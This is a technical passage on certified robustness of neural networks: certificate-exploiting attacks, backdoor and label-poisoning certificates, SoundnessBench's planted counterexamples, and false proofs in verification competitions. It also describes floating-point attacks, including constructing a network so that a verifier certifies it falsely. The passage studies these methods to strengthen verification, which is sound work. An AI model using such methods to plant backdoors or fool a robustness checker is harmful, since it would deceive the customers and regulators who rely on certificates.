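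The same attack helps testers because it tightens the upper bound on the minimum distortion. On smoothed CIFAR-10 models, its perturbations were typically 56 per cent larger than the certified radius. CNN-Cert left a much wider gap on its deeper networks.

*Et Tu Certifications* recommends keeping certificates and class probabilities confidential. This would make attacks harder for outsiders who can only query the model, but it wouldn't stop someone with the weights, who can compute the certificates themselves. Secrecy also makes it harder for customers or regulators to check a developer's claims. Publishing the certified accuracy for a whole test set seems a reasonable compromise, since it doesn't reveal the radius of any particular input.

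### Threats outside evasion

Certificates against evasion take the model's weights as given. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding images with a small symbol and a false label to the training data. The model may then learn to give that label whenever the symbol appears, and a verifier could correctly certify that the false label is stable for such an image.

Certificates against data poisoning need a different threat model. *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023) presents one method, RAB, which applies smoothing to both the training data and the test input and can certify that a backdoor attack has failed.

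For attackers who change only the labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses an earlier result by Rosenfeld and colleagues. The prediction stays the same if the attacker flips at most r training labels, where

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

Here q is the probability that smoothing flips each label, and p is an upper bound on the probability that a rival class then beats the predicted one. With p = 0.01, the certificate covers 19 flipped labels when q = 0.4 and none when q = 0.1. As with noise on images, more randomness gives larger certificates, but only if the model can still learn from the randomised data.

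Evasion certificates don't limit model theft, because they don't bound what an attacker can learn from the model's answers. The certificates still hold if an attacker steals a copy, but the attacker can then use that copy to search for failures outside the certified radius without querying the original again.

A model can fail on unfamiliar inputs even without an attacker. A certificate computed for a foggy photograph is as valid as any other, but if the test set had only clear photographs, certified accuracy doesn't show that the model recognises objects in fog. Weber offers a separate guarantee for such shifts, which bounds the model's average loss on any data distribution within a set distance of the training distribution. Computing the bound requires only black-box access, so it works for large models such as BERT and the image classifier EfficientNet-B7. However, a bound on average loss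 doesn't guarantee that any single prediction is correct.

### What certified accuracy guarantees

Within its threat model, a certificate gives a guarantee that testing with attacks cannot. Mangal and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy under any attack of size ε or less, including attacks not yet invented, is at least its certified accuracy on unaltered data. If the model labels an image correctly and has a certificate for it, no change within ε alters the prediction. If such a change doesn't alter the true label either, the prediction is still correct. Averaging over all images gives this bound.

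The theorem assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters a true label. These assumptions are reasonable for photographs at small radii but much less safe for text, where a one-word edit can reverse the right answer. If a certificate covers such an edit, it proves that the model gives the same answer to both versions, so at least one answer is wrong.

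The proof applies to the whole distribution that the images come from, but researchers measure certified accuracy on a sample. Mangal and colleagues point out that standard statistics can extend the sample result to the distribution. Cohen and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 49 per cent on 500 ImageNet images. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, gives a lower bound of 43.5 per cent for the whole distribution with 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 images, the margin would shrink from 5.5 percentage points to 1.2.

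How much a certificate guarantees also depends on the attacker. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider the ℓp threat model both too weak, because real attackers don't have to limit themselves to small changes, and too strong, because it lets the attacker control every value of the input.

### Mathematics or presentation

A certificate can be correct even if all of these criticisms hold. Converting a radius from one norm to another weakens the guarantee, and a verifier can't detect altered inputs because it has no access to the original. Both limits are mathematical, so clearer wording won't change them. Developers can reduce them only by proving a different property, as TSS does for rotations and RAB does for backdoors.

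For a deployed model, a certified radius is a distance within which the prediction cannot change. Describing it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example is accurate in most experiments, where researchers know the true labels and count only correct predictions, but not in deployment. This is a problem of presentation, and a developer could correct the description without altering any proof.

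Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may become "security theater" that makes people complacent about other protections. They accept that even partial protection improves security, but worry that a user who believes the guarantee is complete may leave out defences that would have stopped an attack. Whether users do this is an empirical question, and Cullen and colleagues call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects expectations. Evidence may be slow to arrive because, as Mangal and colleagues note, few practitioners have adopted certified defences.

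## When the verifier itself is wrong

A certificate can be wrong even when its threat model is well chosen and the method is sound on paper. The program that computes it may contain a bug, misread the property or make rounding errors, and so report a proof of robustness for a network that an attacker can fool.

False proofs are hard to notice because only a counterexample can expose them, and the hardest benchmarks consist of problems on which attacks have already failed. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou, a verifier by Katz and others, reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and no tool had a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

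### Planting a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues build networks with some known answers by training them to misclassify one chosen point in a ball and classify the rest of the ball correctly. Any claimed proof of robustness for that ball is then false. The point has to be hard to find because most verifiers start with an attack such as PGD, and if the attack succeeds, the verifier never runs the code that might contain the bug.

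1. Generate random inputs with random labels. For half of them, choose a point near a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where every value has moved by at least 98 per cent of ε.
2. Train the network on a loss with two parts. One rewards a wrong label at the chosen point, and the other is adversarial training over the ball.
3. Attack the finished network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. Keep only the chosen points whose balls withstand both attacks.

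The two parts of the loss conflict. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead for the wrong class makes the point easier for attacks to find, so the first part stops rewarding a larger lead once it reaches 0.01. For the second part, they train on the changes that PGD found in the last 300 rounds. In their tests on one architecture, training on only the latest changes produced no hidden counterexamples.

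The hidden points lie very close to a class boundary. On a network with a ball of radius 0.5, the average distance from a hidden point to a correctly classified one was 0.00026.

The benchmark has 26 small networks, each with 10 to 75 input values, and 206 hidden counterexamples. It also has 260 ordinary instances without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every proof is false.

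### Three of four verifiers reported false proofs

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance. The table counts the false proofs:

| Network type | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional or fully connected, with ReLU | 137 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With average pooling | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| With tanh | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
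| With sigmoid | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 | 0 | Not supported | 19 |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from runs that split activations. In runs that split input ranges instead, α,β-CROWN produced seven false proofs and NeuralSAT produced four. The 2024 version of Marabou produced none, but it doesn't support vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces the values in a small window with their average and then moves the window along by a fixed step. auto_LiRPA assumed that the step always equals the window's width, so that windows never overlap. When they did overlap, it gave wrong bounds without any warning.

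A row of three values shows how such an assumption can produce a false certificate. Let each value lie between −1 and 1, and let windows of width two give the averages (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₂ + x₃)/2. If the margin is 1.8 plus both averages, it equals

1.8 + 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃,

which can fall to −0.2. A program that counts x₂ in only one window gives it a coefficient of 0.5 and computes a minimum of 0.3. It would certify the network even though an attacker can change the prediction.

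The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and the fix repaired both verifiers. Nobody has established the cause of Marabou's errors, but its developers suspect the way it works with the optimiser Gurobi.

Many of the zeros in the table are weak evidence of soundness, because a verifier that can't complete any proof for a type of network won't report a false one either, even if it has bugs. On the ordinary instances, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved nothing for the vision transformers or the tanh networks, and PyRAT proved nothing for the networks with average pooling.

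An experiment with artificial bugs points to the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to shrink the input ball and the ranges inside the network by a fixed share. On four convolutional networks, the ranges had to shrink by 26 to 50 per cent before the benchmark exposed any false proof. They present this as evidence that the benchmark works, but it would have missed a bug that made every range a fifth too narrow. Shrinking the ball by more than 2 per cent excludes the planted point, so the verifiers probably avoided false proofs only because their bounds were still too loose.

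### Wrong results in the competitions

VNN-COMP used versions of SoundnessBench in 2025 and 2026, but its scoring still relies on other tools' counterexamples rather than the benchmark's known answers. The organisers say in both years' reports that they will explore using those answers.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, reported counterexamples to all 50 instances. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of these and CORA for 18, and under the strict rule neither lost points for them. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed counterexamples a tolerance of one millionth, NeuralSAT's errors across the regular track rose from 5 to 17 and CORA's from 2 to 20. The increases of 12 and 18 match the numbers of disputed proofs, so the added errors are almost certainly those proofs. However, a counterexample that counts only with a tolerance doesn't refute a proof about exact numbers. The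 benchmark's designers could determine which results are correct by checking the points they planted.

The 2026 results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again. These are some of the regular-track totals:

| Tool | Instances solved | Errors | Benchmarks with the most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
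| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | None |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Distribution shift (7), collision avoidance (3) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |

The errors include false proofs and invalid counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues don't separate them. The difference matters because an invalid counterexample only raises a false alarm. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug made the program write out its counterexamples incorrectly, which probably explains most of its 955 errors.

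Vibecheck, which came second, had no errors even though its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This good record doesn't establish that the program is sound. SobolBox earned points for 204 claimed proofs in the same track because no other tool refuted them, although its developer openly describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound".

The vision transformer benchmark again produced a result that nobody could check. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool more than 111. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the full score and α,β-CROWN's score fell to 61.5. ACT may have a better method for attention, but there are reasons to doubt its result. Marabou's perfect result on this benchmark in 2023 was unsound, and ACT proved only 35 instances on the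 convolutional CIFAR-100 networks, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's developers say it compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network to detect unsoundness, but this comparison can miss a wrong bound.

A verifier can also prove the wrong property. The competition's original format for writing properties had no precise syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and these parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. A new version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and shared parsers for several programming languages.

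### Rounding errors

A proof usually treats a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven. In that format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the next larger number it can store is 100,000,008. The sum

100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000

therefore gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, and 1 when it subtracts first. If a network's margin were this sum minus 0.5, the order of the additions would decide the prediction.

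Rounding errors in ordinary networks are much smaller and matter only when the margin is close to zero, but an attacker can search for inputs where it is. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) gives an efficient method for finding inputs to an already trained network that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. It also shows how to construct a network that makes an incomplete verifier give wrong results. The second attack matters when the network's supplier benefits from the certificate, for example a vendor whose customer requires one.

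Rounding errors can occur in both the verifier's calculations and the network's. Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier has to account for both, either exactly or with a conservative bound on the error. Even a verifier that calculated perfectly in real numbers would be analyzing a slightly different function from the one the deployed computer runs.

Differences between machines led to two rankings in the 2025 competition. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used against another tool's proof, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance can both earn full points. Ladner and colleagues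 call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that their reference run is also a floating-point calculation.

### Outward rounding and safety margins

Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Singh and colleagues' original version of DeepZ uses this method. It makes the ranges slightly wider and requires control over how each operation rounds.

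PyRAT's developers also claim floating-point soundness. As of 2026, they limit this claim to runs on CPUs, although PyRAT uses GPUs to handle large networks. Users may therefore have to choose between the guarantee and speed. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit format makes rounding errors far smaller but doesn't eliminate them, and it takes twice the memory.

Another remedy is to reserve part of the margin for rounding. Suppose rounding can change a network's margin by at most η. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the ℓ2 radius then becomes

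(margin − η) / (√2 L).

With a margin of 0.5 and an η of 0.0001, the radius shrinks by only 0.02 per cent. However, it is difficult to find a value of η that holds for every input in the ball and for the hardware that will run the network. A guessed value makes false certificates less likely, but the result is no longer a proof.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also record its proof for a separate program to check. In the two-pixel example that α,β-CROWN settles with three cases, the proof would list the cases, the slope of each line and the values of β. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole ball and recompute the bound for each one. It wouldn't need to repeat the search, because any permitted slope and any β of at least 0 give a valid bound. Bugs in the search, which makes up much of a fast verifier's code, could then waste time but couldn't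 produce a false certificate.

A checker would catch a proof with a missing case. It would catch the average-pooling bug only if it had its own, correct rule for that layer. A checker built on auto_LiRPA would have repeated the mistake, just as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave the same wrong answer. The checker also has to account for its own rounding errors, and the proof record grows with every case.

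Zhou and colleagues note that each proof-producing tool they know of works with only one verifier, so it can't check results from most others. NeuralSAT's developers have since published work on generating and checking proofs. The competition's organisers call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal, so a tool can still win without providing any.

### Whether more architectures mean more errors

Each bounding rule that developers add for a new operation can introduce a mistake. The original SoundnessBench results are consistent with this, since all the false proofs were on networks with average pooling, tanh or attention. The plain ReLU networks produced none, although they had two thirds of the hidden counterexamples. The faulty rule for average pooling was mathematically simple, because averaging is linear, but the developers had written it for only the layer's most common setting, and the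 error appeared when someone used another.

In the 2026 competition, verifiers also made errors on networks with familiar layers. NeuralSAT made eight errors on the competition's version of SoundnessBench, which uses only standard operations such as convolutions and ReLUs. NeuralSAT and nnenum made most of their errors on sentence classifiers with just two fully connected layers. Some or all of these errors may be invalid counterexamples, but they still come from the code for ordinary networks.

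A narrow tool like CNN-Cert has fewer rules that can be wrong, but also fewer people testing it. Its repository is archived, so users would have to correct any false bound in their own copies. auto_LiRPA has many more rules, and when its developers fixed a reported bug, the fix reached two leading verifiers. But agreement between tools built on the same library is weak evidence that a proof is correct. A second verifier with separate bounding code is a better check.

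Developers who add support for an operation to a verifier can train a small network that contains the operation, plant a counterexample and check whether the verifier wrongly reports a proof. This test is informative only if the verifier can also prove similar instances without planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT couldn't do so for the vision transformers in SoundnessBench.
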